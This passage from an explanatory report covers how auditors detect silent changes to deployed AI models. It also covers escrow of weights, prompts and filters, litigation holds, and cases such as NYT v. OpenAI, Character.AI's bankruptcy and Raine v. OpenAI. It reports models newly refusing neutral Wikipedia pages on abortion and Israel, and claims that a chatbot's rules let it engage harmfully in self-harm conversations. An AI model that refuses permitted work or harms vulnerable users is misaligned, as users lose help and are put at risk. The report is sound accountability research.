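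The method works only on endpoints that provide log probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The newer method from Chauvin and colleagues, published in February 2026, needs only ordinary text. With randomness turned off, a model normally gives the same first word every time. But for a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

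Suppose one such prompt produces "Yes" and "No" equally often. Three identical answers would be weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model gives them a quarter of the time. But an unchanged model would give three identical answers to each of five unrelated prompts like this only (1/4)<sup>5</sup> of the time, or about 0.1%. The researchers collected 50 reference answers per prompt, then used five prompts with three answers each.

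| What the auditor compares | Access needed | Ranking accuracy | Yearly cost, hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | Text | 67% | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | Log probabilities | 92% | $0.14 |
| First words that are nearly tied | Text, with randomness turned off | 90% | $2.20 |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would give 50%. All costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The first two figures come from tests on five small models and the last from nine, so the comparison is approximate.

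In a trial on 53 commercial endpoints, the newer method detected eight lasting changes in 23 days. One was Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model, a rare case where a provider's own record confirms what outsiders measured. Checking one of these cheaper models hourly would cost an average of 52 cents a year. In a larger search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found usable prompts for 73% to 78% of them, depending on how hard they looked. They excluded expensive endpoints, so the trial doesn't show how well the method works on the leading developers' flagship models.

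More recent work extends such tests to other products. *AgentProv (2026)* compares which tools an agent chooses when given the same kinds of task. If the health assistant used to open its drug database for 90% of dosage questions and now does so for 60%, an auditor could detect the change without judging any answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims? (2026)* proposes a low-cost test for relays, which resell access to other companies' models.

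### Tracking refusals

A general test may miss changes that affect only one topic. AI Watchman, the refusal tracker, looks for these by asking models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Dai and colleagues use the same version of each page in every round, so a new refusal can't result from an edit to Wikipedia. A round takes about ten days, and the system starts one every two weeks.

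Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the week of September 2, GPT-5 began refusing 20% of the pages on abortion, after refusing none before. OpenAI had not announced any policy change on abortion. Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but say they can only speculate about a connection.

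The percentages look dramatic because the counts are small. No topic has more than about ten pages, and the rise for GPT-5 came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Models can also respond differently to the same page, so one refusal could be chance. To check this, the researchers sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. These results make a real increase in abortion refusals likely, but the researchers report no similar repeat test for Israel.

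### Why the cause stays hidden

During the same period, the log-probability monitoring found no change at any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints it covered, which included GPT-4.1 in August. Both findings could be right. OpenAI could have adjusted a filter that reacts to certain topics but not to the letter "x", or made a change too small to cross the monitoring's high threshold. Some of the new refusals could also have been random. Only OpenAI's records could show which of these explanations is correct.

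New weights, quantization, an edited system prompt and different chips can all shift a model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues detected one change that left the probabilities the same and altered only the text attached to them. It probably reflected a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

People can also misread what has changed. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Code from the June versions at first seemed less likely to run, but *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* reports that it did better once the researchers corrected superficial formatting. The model had started presenting its code differently, and the researchers had initially counted this as failure.

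Test requests can miss a fault that affects only a small share of traffic. When Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 15 test requests would have had only an 11% chance of including at least one that reached a misconfigured server. When the error peaked at 16% of requests, the chance would have been 93%, but one or two odd answers might still not have triggered an alarm.

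### No test without an earlier sample

A two-sample test needs answers from both dates. If a patient is harmed in April and the investigation begins in July, nobody can still collect the April system's answers to 250 questions. Running the test in July shows only how the July system behaves. The nearly tied prompts don't help either, because an auditor has to find them before the model changes, and those that work for one model rarely work for another.

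Auditors have to save the model's answers before anyone knows there will be a dispute. This takes little space, since 250 answers of about 1,000 characters each come to roughly 250 kilobytes. They should also save the prompts, the settings and the requested model name, and get a trusted timestamp for the whole file.

An auditor may be able to check an old answer directly if the developer cooperates. *DiFR (2025)* compares an answer's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model produces from the same random seed. If the developer had kept the weights, the full prompt and the seed, an auditor could use this method on the conversation that harmed the patient, even years after the company had retired the model.

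## Escrow and sealed deposits

An expert can check an old answer against the model that produced it only if someone has kept the model, its prompt and its settings. A developer that expects a lawsuit has a motive to get rid of them, and one that runs out of money may have no staff to look after them. Escrow addresses both problems by placing a copy of all three with a third party, which releases it on conditions agreed beforehand.

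### How software escrow works

Businesses have long used escrow to protect themselves against the failure of a software supplier. Suppose a hospital licenses a program for scheduling operations. It normally gets only the compiled program, which its staff can run but not repair, so if the supplier closes, nobody can fix the next fault. The hospital, the supplier and an escrow agent therefore sign an agreement, which typically works like this:

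1. The supplier sends the agent the source code, build instructions, a list of outside components and any passwords needed.
2. The agent checks the deposit. The cheapest check confirms that the files are present and readable. In a fuller one, an engineer builds the program on a clean machine and compares it with the one the hospital uses.
3. The supplier sends a new deposit after each major release, or at fixed intervals.
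4. If the supplier goes out of business or stops supporting the program, the hospital asks for the deposit. The agent tells the supplier, which has a set time to object, and an arbitrator settles any dispute.
5. The hospital gets the code, with permission to use it only to keep its own system running.

An investigator would need a different agreement. A patient harmed by the health assistant won't have signed the contract, so it must let a court or regulator demand the deposit on behalf of people who can't be identified when it is signed. Serious harm must be enough for release, even if the developer is financially healthy. Since the developer may be the defendant, it must not be able to withdraw the deposit, block its release merely by objecting, or end the agreement by not paying the fee.

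An escrow agent that serves only the hospital can discard old versions of the program, since the hospital wants the latest one. But an investigator wants the version from the day of the harm, so the agent has to keep every version and record when each arrived. It also has to check that the deposit matches the running system, for example by sending the same prompts to both and applying a two-sample test to the outputs.

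ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, already requires companies that sell domain names to deposit their customers' registration data regularly, so that customers keep their domains if a seller fails. The deposits continue whether or not anyone suspects trouble, which an investigator would also want.

### What an AI deposit would contain

The weights take up most of the space. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 2 terabytes of storage. The other figures below are rough assumptions for a large developer that releases new weights every month.

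| Item | Size of one deposit | Deposits a year | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | 12 | 24 TB |
| Safety classifiers | 16 GB | 52 | 0.8 TB |
| Serving code, compiler and libraries | 20 GB | 52 | 1.0 TB |
| Evaluation results | 20 GB | 12 | 0.2 TB |
| Prompts, settings and routing rules | 100 KB | 18,250 | 0.002 TB |

That comes to about 26 terabytes a year. At an assumed archive price of $1 per terabyte per month, keeping three copies of a year's data for ten years would cost 26 × 3 × 120, or about $9,400. The prompts and settings change most often, but they would fit on a memory stick, and they could be enough on their own to show whether the pharmacist rule was in place.

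The serving code belongs in the deposit because weights alone may not reproduce an answer. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, because it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does billions of sums for every token, and their order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When two words are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

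Bugs outside the weights also matter. An expert with only the weights would have rebuilt a system without Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault, and it would have worked better than the one customers were using.

Running even a complete deposit may not reproduce the original answer word for word, because the deposit doesn't include the other requests the server was handling at the same time. It is often better to feed the original answer through the deposited model and check how probable each token was. A very improbable answer would suggest that the deposit isn't what was running or that someone has altered the transcript.

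### Depositing the file or only its hash

A developer can place the prompt file in escrow, or keep the file and log a salted hash of it. The hash costs almost nothing and wouldn't reveal the prompt if stolen. It can confirm that a prompt produced later is the original, but it can't be used to recover a lost prompt or to compel the developer to produce one.

The best choice depends on the item. Prompts, thresholds and routing rules are small and not very dangerous if stolen, so the developer might as well deposit them in full on the day they go live. Weights are large and dangerous if stolen, so a hash on release day may be enough at first, with a full deposit required when the developer retires the model, sells the business or learns of a serious harm. Classifiers are a harder case because a thief could test jailbreaks against them in private. The developer should probably deposit them too,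 but encrypted.

### Who should hold it

A commercial agent has the contracts, the vaults and staff who know how to test a deposit, but it may have no experience protecting material that a foreign intelligence service wants. A regulator can compel deposits and doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but it may also be suing the developer, which could reasonably object to an opponent holding its weights. A court can appoint a neutral expert only once there is a case, and by then the April configuration may be gone, so the expert is better suited to supervising the opening of a deposit than to storing it.

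The developer can avoid relying on any one of them by encrypting the deposit and splitting the decryption key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random number, such as 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, whose height at *x* = 0 is the key. The holders get the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). One point isn't enough to find the key, because lines through it can have any height at *x* = 0. Two points determine the line. The first two holders, for example, subtract 10 from 13 to get the slope, 3, then subtract 3 from 10 to get the key. Real keys are much larger numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

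With a parabola instead of the line, recovering the key takes three shares. A developer could create five, keep one, and give the others to a court registry, a regulator, an escrow agent and a university. Any three holders could open the deposit, so it would still be recoverable if two lost their shares, and the developer could not stop the others from opening it. Two dishonest holders could not open it on their own. Each month's deposit needs its own key, because otherwise an investigator who opened April's could also read all the other months' deposits.

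Splitting the key doesn't show that the encrypted deposit contains anything useful. A developer could encrypt a blank disk and hand out five valid key shares, so the agent has to inspect the files before the developer encrypts them.

### Promises to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from that date on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". This is retention rather than escrow, because Anthropic keeps the weights itself. It also promised to interview each model about its deployment when retiring it, and to keep the transcripts.

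Anthropic's reasons for the commitment are safety, research, users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare. Anthropic doesn't mention investigating harms, which may be why the commitment leaves out system prompts, classifiers and serving code. The commitment also doesn't specify whether a model that is slightly retrained but keeps its name counts as a separate model, and it names no outside holder who could object if Anthropic changed its mind.

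Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but has kept it available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still choose the model in the Claude app and that others can request API access. Outsiders can therefore still test it, at least under today's prompts. Keeping a model available costs much more than storing its weights, and the company has not committed to doing it for every model because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

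In November 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz praised these steps in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* as going beyond anything he had seen at other labs. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT earlier that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would keep the weights on a hard drive for future historians. Investigators couldn't rely on that informal remark about one model. Developers that publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama, have in effect left a copy with everyone who downloaded them, but this doesn't preserve the prompts or filters used in the developers' own products.

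### Character.AI

A promise that lasts only as long as the company doesn't help once the company fails. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. At least seven families had sued it over suicides or other harm that they attributed to its chatbots, according to Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. Anyone investigating such a case would want the model and filters that were in use on the day of each conversation.

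Character.AI put substantially all its assets up for sale "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On December 2 it announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for less than three weeks, won the platform, including the AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made Character.AI name the backer of Smirks and Pangs, the investment firm Octave Advisors. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

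Most of the argument has concerned who may have the users' chats, but some filings bear on evidence. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), the states wrote that Character.AI had told its proposed buyer it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Those records could help show whether a model had learned from children's conversations.

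The buyer may have little reason to keep such material. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the contract signed on November 16, the company's assurances about consent, age checks and minors lapse when the sale closes. The contract also calls for a court finding that the buyer isn't liable for earlier "user interactions". With that finding, the buyer would have no need to keep a filter that failed to stop an old conversation. It could delete superseded models and prompts to save space, unless another term or the judge's order prevents this. The price has more than tripled since the contract was signed, and other terms may have changed too.

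The sale excludes accounts belonging to under-18s. According to Dupré, the states count 2.1 million of them among more than 21 million American accounts. These accounts probably matter most to future claims. In its announcement, the company didn't say whether it will delete them or who would store them. Once the sale closes, the company will have no platform and perhaps no engineers.

Privacy law may require the destruction of models that escrow would preserve. On November 20 the states asked the judge to exclude sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. In one from 2022, Jones writes, the order covered models built with information from children under 13. Destroying Character.AI's models would remove the best evidence of how they behaved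 towards children. A sealed copy that only a court could open would preserve that evidence, but it might also preserve the children's words, because models can retain pieces of their training data. Where that risk is too high, a court could have experts test the model before anyone deletes it, and keep the results.

The record of claims has had more attention. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, wants Character.AI to "make a record regarding previous iterations" of its privacy policy and how it told users about changes, Smalley reports. The company revised the policy on July 1, while looking for a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the current clause, which lets the company "disclose certain information" when it sells assets. The Trustee called the clause ambiguous because it doesn't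 mention selling the data. Users who signed up in 2024 may have agreed to different terms.

The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe involved a similar history. *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, draws on a report by a court-appointed privacy ombudsman who traced the company's privacy statement back to 2007. Every version warned that a buyer of the business might get customers' data, and in 2022 the company added a reference to bankruptcy. The judge approved the sale. Between the bankruptcy filing and that approval, about 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts, so news of a company's failure can lead customers to delete their records, for good reasons.

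Selling a failed company's records can also preserve them. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that internal chats, code repositories and evaluation records may be valuable to other developers as training data. A buyer may therefore pay to keep files that a liquidator would have wiped, though not in order to show them to the families.

If Character.AI had deposited each configuration with an outsider when it went live, the outcome of the auction would matter much less to an investigator. Its announcement doesn't mention any such deposit. AI developers and their business customers may well have private escrow agreements, since these contracts are usually confidential. But an agreement written to keep a customer's service running would give a harmed user no right to the files. An evidence deposit also shouldn't depend on bankruptcy to trigger it, because American courts can refuse to enforce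 contract terms that take effect only when a company becomes insolvent.

### Objections

Theft is the most serious objection to escrow, since a second copy of the weights gives thieves a second target. Encrypting the copy with a split key removes most of this risk, because a stolen disk is then unreadable. The files are exposed mainly while the escrow agent checks them. The agent's engineers could run the check inside the developer's building, on machines with no network connection, then watch the files being encrypted and leave with the sealed disk. Some models may be too dangerous even for this. For those, the developer could deposit only a hash and be required to keep the file.

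Developers will also worry about trade secrets, especially if a rival is on the other side of the lawsuit. Patent courts already deal with this by letting experts read source code on an isolated computer in a locked room. An expert could examine a model in the same way and report only whether the pharmacist rule was in the prompt and how the model responded to it.

Storing a deposited model is cheap, as the figures above show, but testing it costs more. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the chips for an eight-hour test would cost $600. Paying engineers to get an unfamiliar system running would cost far more, so it makes sense to run a full test for each major release and simpler checks for other releases.

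Stale deposits are a weakness of ordinary escrow. Anthropic's instruction to give shorter answers lasted four days in April 2026, and a single deposit made at a random time that quarter would have had about a 4% chance of including it. The deployment software should therefore send each new prompt and filter to the escrow agent automatically, as it would to a public log. To discourage a developer from depositing one prompt and running another, the agent can test the live service against the deposit several times a year, on unannounced dates.

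## Litigation holds and preservation orders

If nobody has deposited a copy elsewhere, an investigator depends on the developer's own files, and on the law to stop the developer from deleting them. In the United States, the main protection is the duty to preserve evidence, which applies to anyone who expects a lawsuit, even without a court order. Companies comply by imposing a litigation hold, which suspends routine deletion of material that might be relevant to the case.

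### When the duty begins

A company must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects litigation, which may be months before anyone sues. Judges developed this duty case by case, and no general statute fixes the day it starts. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination case, a New York judge ruled in 2003 that the bank's duty had begun in April 2001, about four months before Laura Zubulake filed a formal charge. By that April, some of her colleagues were labelling emails about her as lawyer-client communications.

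A general fear of being sued does not trigger the duty to preserve records. If it did, a developer with 100 million users would have to keep everything forever. In the health assistant case, an email from the patient's daughter blaming the chatbot and asking for compensation would probably trigger the duty. But if the family complains only to the hospital, the developer may not know about the harm, and its software can lawfully keep deleting records.

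Claimants' lawyers often send a preservation letter well before they sue. For an AI system, the letter should name the weights, the full system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the routing rules and the conversation at issue. A request for "all relevant documents" lets the developer argue that a classifier isn't a document.

### What a hold does inside the company

The legal department writes to employees likely to have evidence and tells them what to keep. Engineers switch off the programs that would delete the evidence and often copy it to separate storage. The lawyers repeat the notice from time to time, check that people are following it, and lift the hold when the case ends.

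Lightcap (2025) wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that OpenAI stored the ChatGPT conversations under its litigation hold separately from its other data, and that only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open them.

Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, advise companies to prepare before a case arises. They suggest an inventory of prompts, outputs, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text), telemetry and retention settings, along with controls that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. This works well for conversations, but it leaves out most of the configuration record. A hold for the health assistant would have to interrupt several unrelated processes:

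| Material | How it normally disappears | What the hold has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Scheduled deletion, or a user's request | Pause deletion for the affected users |
| System prompt | The next version overwrites it | Copy every version from the relevant weeks |
| Filters | Engineers replace them and discard old ones | Keep the old files and thresholds |
| Weights | Staff clear the storage after retirement | Block deletion of the snapshot |
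| Staff messages | The chat program erases them | Turn off erasure for named employees |

These measures cannot recover records that have already been deleted. Suppose the patient uses the assistant on April 3 and deletes the chat a week later. If the developer erases deleted chats after 30 days, its copy will be gone by May 10. A lawyer's letter that arrives on July 1 will preserve the system prompt in use in July and whatever survives from April. A developer that already keeps every configuration manifest would lose the conversation but could still show whether the pharmacist rule was in place on April 3.

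### When evidence has already been lost

In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists what a court must find before it can impose a sanction:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it anticipated litigation.
2. It failed to take reasonable steps to do so.
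3. Nobody can restore or replace the information through additional discovery, the process in which the parties obtain evidence from each other and from third parties.

If the loss has also damaged the other side's case, the court can order measures to repair the damage, such as letting the claimant tell the jury what is missing. Severe sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable, instruct the jury accordingly, or decide the case against the party that lost it. Florida Justice, a legal website, describes the same two levels of response.

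Losing evidence through carelessness carried a greater risk before December 2015. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several federal appeals courts, including the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the Ninth, which covers California, had held that negligence could justify an adverse inference, meaning that a jury could assume the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. The committee that rewrote the rule was worried about the cost of these differing standards to litigants, according to its notes, reprinted by the e-Discovery Team. Companies were keeping far more than they needed because they feared being punished for losing evidence.

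The requirement to prove intent favors a developer with poor records. If its engineers routinely overwrote old filters and nobody thought to stop them after the lawyer's letter came, a claimant would struggle to meet it. The court could still order lesser measures, but the claimant would have to explain how the lost filter would have helped their case when nobody can examine it. The third condition also gives developers a reason to use escrow, since a prompt isn't lost if an outside agent still has a copy.

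Courts sometimes find that a party let evidence be destroyed on purpose. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had let employees decide whether to save their internal chats during antitrust litigation over its app store, even though unsaved chats were deleted after 24 hours. The judge concluded that Google had intended to keep the messages out of the case. When Epic Games' case against Google went to trial that year, the jury was told in December that it could infer the lost chats were unfavourable to Google.

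Many lawsuits over chatbots are in state courts, which have their own rules on lost evidence. California protects companies that lose electronic evidence through the routine, good-faith operation of their systems. In a 2023 case involving a school district's lost video, a state appeals court held that this protection ends once litigation is reasonably foreseeable.

### The New York Times and OpenAI's deleted chats

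The best-known preservation order against an AI developer comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, over the use of its articles to train their models, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was still deleting some of these conversations.

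Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would keep those chats without an order. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including data that privacy laws might require it to erase.

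Two days later, OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider. It argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations and that nobody had shown the deleted ones would add anything. It also objected to the engineering burden and the effect on users' privacy. Wang (2025) refused on May 16, recalling a hypothetical from the January hearing in which a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence.

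If users deleted chats that reproduced articles more often than other chats, the surviving chats would understate how often reproduction occurs. Suppose users delete a tenth of all chats, and 5 in every 1,000 deleted chats reproduce an article, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The true rate is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 5), or 1.4 per 1,000, but the rate among the surviving chats would be 1 per 1,000. A larger sample of surviving chats wouldn't correct the error. Judge Wang didn't find that deleted chats differed in this way, but left the question open and kept the preservation order in force so that it could still be answered.

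At a hearing on May 27, Wang told OpenAI that the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Wang also confirmed that the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and objected publicly. Its chief operating officer, Lightcap, called the demand an overreach that "fundamentally conflicts" with its privacy commitments. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, although its stated policy made an exception for legal obligations.

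Judge Stein upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) took effect on October 9, but OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data had ended on September 26, after 136 days. Maatman and colleagues explain that OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from some accounts on an agreed list.

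OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. The April start fits its 30-day deletion schedule, because a chat deleted in mid-April would not yet have been permanently erased when the order arrived. The order could not preserve anything already erased in the 16 months since the lawsuit was filed.

The publishers then asked for a sample, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as 20 million conversations chosen at random from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample can't include chats erased at users' request before the preservation order, so it has the weakness that worried Wang.

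OpenAI proposed to hand over only the conversations in the sample that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and Stein agreed in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Chats with no trace of a Times article could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang found three protections for users sufficient: reducing the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting the parties' use of the logs by court order. Dane Stuckey, writing for OpenAI, said the company would fight any access that made the conversations public.

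In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, all from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Selecting those logs requires a reliable configuration record that shows when the filter launched and, if OpenAI introduced it in stages, which users had it when.

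The publishers had meanwhile asked for sanctions, and they filed a further motion on July 9. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. The publishers rely partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier statements (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

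The strongest sanctions for the deleted logs would require proof of intent. OpenAI can point out that it was following an ordinary deletion schedule and that Wang declined to order wholesale preservation in January 2025. The publishers can answer that a lawsuit obliges a defendant to suspend its deletion schedule even without a court order. If the testimony shows that OpenAI knew it could search the logs while telling the court it could not, an innocent explanation would be harder to believe.

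### Orders to preserve the system itself

The May 2025 order required OpenAI to keep conversations, but not the model weights, system prompts or filters behind them. No publicly reported American order appears to require any AI developer to keep these, though one could exist under seal or in a case that has had little coverage.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while it was facing lawsuits over that model's behaviour. It could withdraw the model without deleting it, and it already had an ordinary duty to preserve evidence. But under that duty the company decides what is relevant, and a claimant might not find out for a year that OpenAI had kept the weights and discarded the filters. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to keep the weights of released models, but it could keep that promise and still discard the filters.

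A court order could close this gap by naming each component and the dates concerned. The Times dispute suggests that a judge will act quickly when a party identifies material about to disappear and explains why it matters. An order for the health assistant might cover the files behind every entry in its configuration manifest for April 1 to 14. These files contain little personal data, so keeping them would be far less intrusive than keeping millions of strangers' chats, and probably cheaper.

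### Grok and the European Commission

European regulators can order a company to keep evidence without waiting for a lawsuit. Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the European Commission require a very large platform to keep documents the Commission needs to assess compliance. In January 2025 the Commission told X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of that year.

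On January 8, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had extended its preservation order to X to cover all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026. X users had been getting Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The Commission opened a formal investigation later that month.

A preservation order like this can cover documents that employees haven't written yet, and it can apply even if nobody outside the company is preparing a claim. But it can't preserve work the company never did. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act had assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so there may be little written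 analysis to preserve.

It is less clear whether the order covers the model itself. "Documents and data" could include old weights and filters, but X might read the words more narrowly. This matters because xAI planned to retire three Grok models from its API in May, in the middle of the retention period. Vergnolle notes that Grok comes in three variants and argues that it is either part of X's service or a related system under the Act. X could dispute that for the versions it offers outside the social network.

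According to Vergnolle, the investigation was still open on December 3. The order is due to expire on December 31, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced an extension. It announced the last extension about a week after the earlier order was due to expire, so it may be late again. A company could delete something during even a short gap, although X would take a considerable risk by doing so during an investigation.

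### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These subjects fall partly within both the claim record and the configuration record.

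The FTC also tells recipients of its standard civil investigative demand, which it often uses in consumer cases, to suspend routine destruction of relevant documents. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. But a request for documents about a safeguard may not preserve the safeguard itself unless the agency also asks for the software and its settings.

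### Raine v. OpenAI and the dated guidelines

Conversations and configurations usually come from the defendant's files, but claimants can sometimes use public documents. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their son, who had used ChatGPT. That October they amended the complaint to argue that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm. Their evidence included three versions of the company's behaviour guidelines, cited from OpenAI's own websites.

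The plaintiffs' *News Alert* (2025) quotes the oldest version, from 2022, as telling ChatGPT to "provide a refusal" to such requests. OpenAI published the first Model Spec on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Model Spec told the model to let users feel "heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". It also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.

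The complaint also alleges that on February 12, 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its category of "disallowed content" and instead told the model to take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm.

Because OpenAI kept these copies online, its lawyers can't easily dispute the wording, and anyone can check the plaintiffs' claims against them. The news alert, for example, quotes the February rule as "take care in risky situations", which sounds weaker than the complaint's "take extra care". A topic removed from one category may also reappear elsewhere in a document, so a court would have to read the whole February text before accepting that OpenAI had downgraded the rule.

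The web addresses of the two Model Spec files include their dates, but the 2022 file's address doesn't. The plaintiffs treat the rule in the 2022 file as being in force until May 2024, but the file alone isn't enough to prove that.

The gap between the guidelines and the running model is larger. Publishing a new specification doesn't change a model's weights or system prompt, although the complaint describes the February revision as "reprogramming". OpenAI might have trained the model to follow the new rule weeks earlier, months later or only in part. To connect the revision to particular answers, the plaintiffs would need the GPT-4o versions, prompts and filters from the months before and after it, and a test of how each version responded.

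OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November and relied on a different part of the claim record, its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from bypassing safeguards. Both sides therefore need the exact documents that applied during the conversations.

By December 2026, 33 lawsuits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman in the same court, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. The Raines' case is probably among them. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter law on defective products. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the claimants will have to say which design was defective, so they will need to identify the configuration each person used.

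### Getting an archived page into evidence

A claimant who finds a developer's old promise in a web archive still has to persuade a court that the page is genuine. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a fairly low bar, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the page is what the claimant says it is. A witness who knows how the archive works can supply that evidence. The developer can then try to convince the jury that the page isn't genuine.

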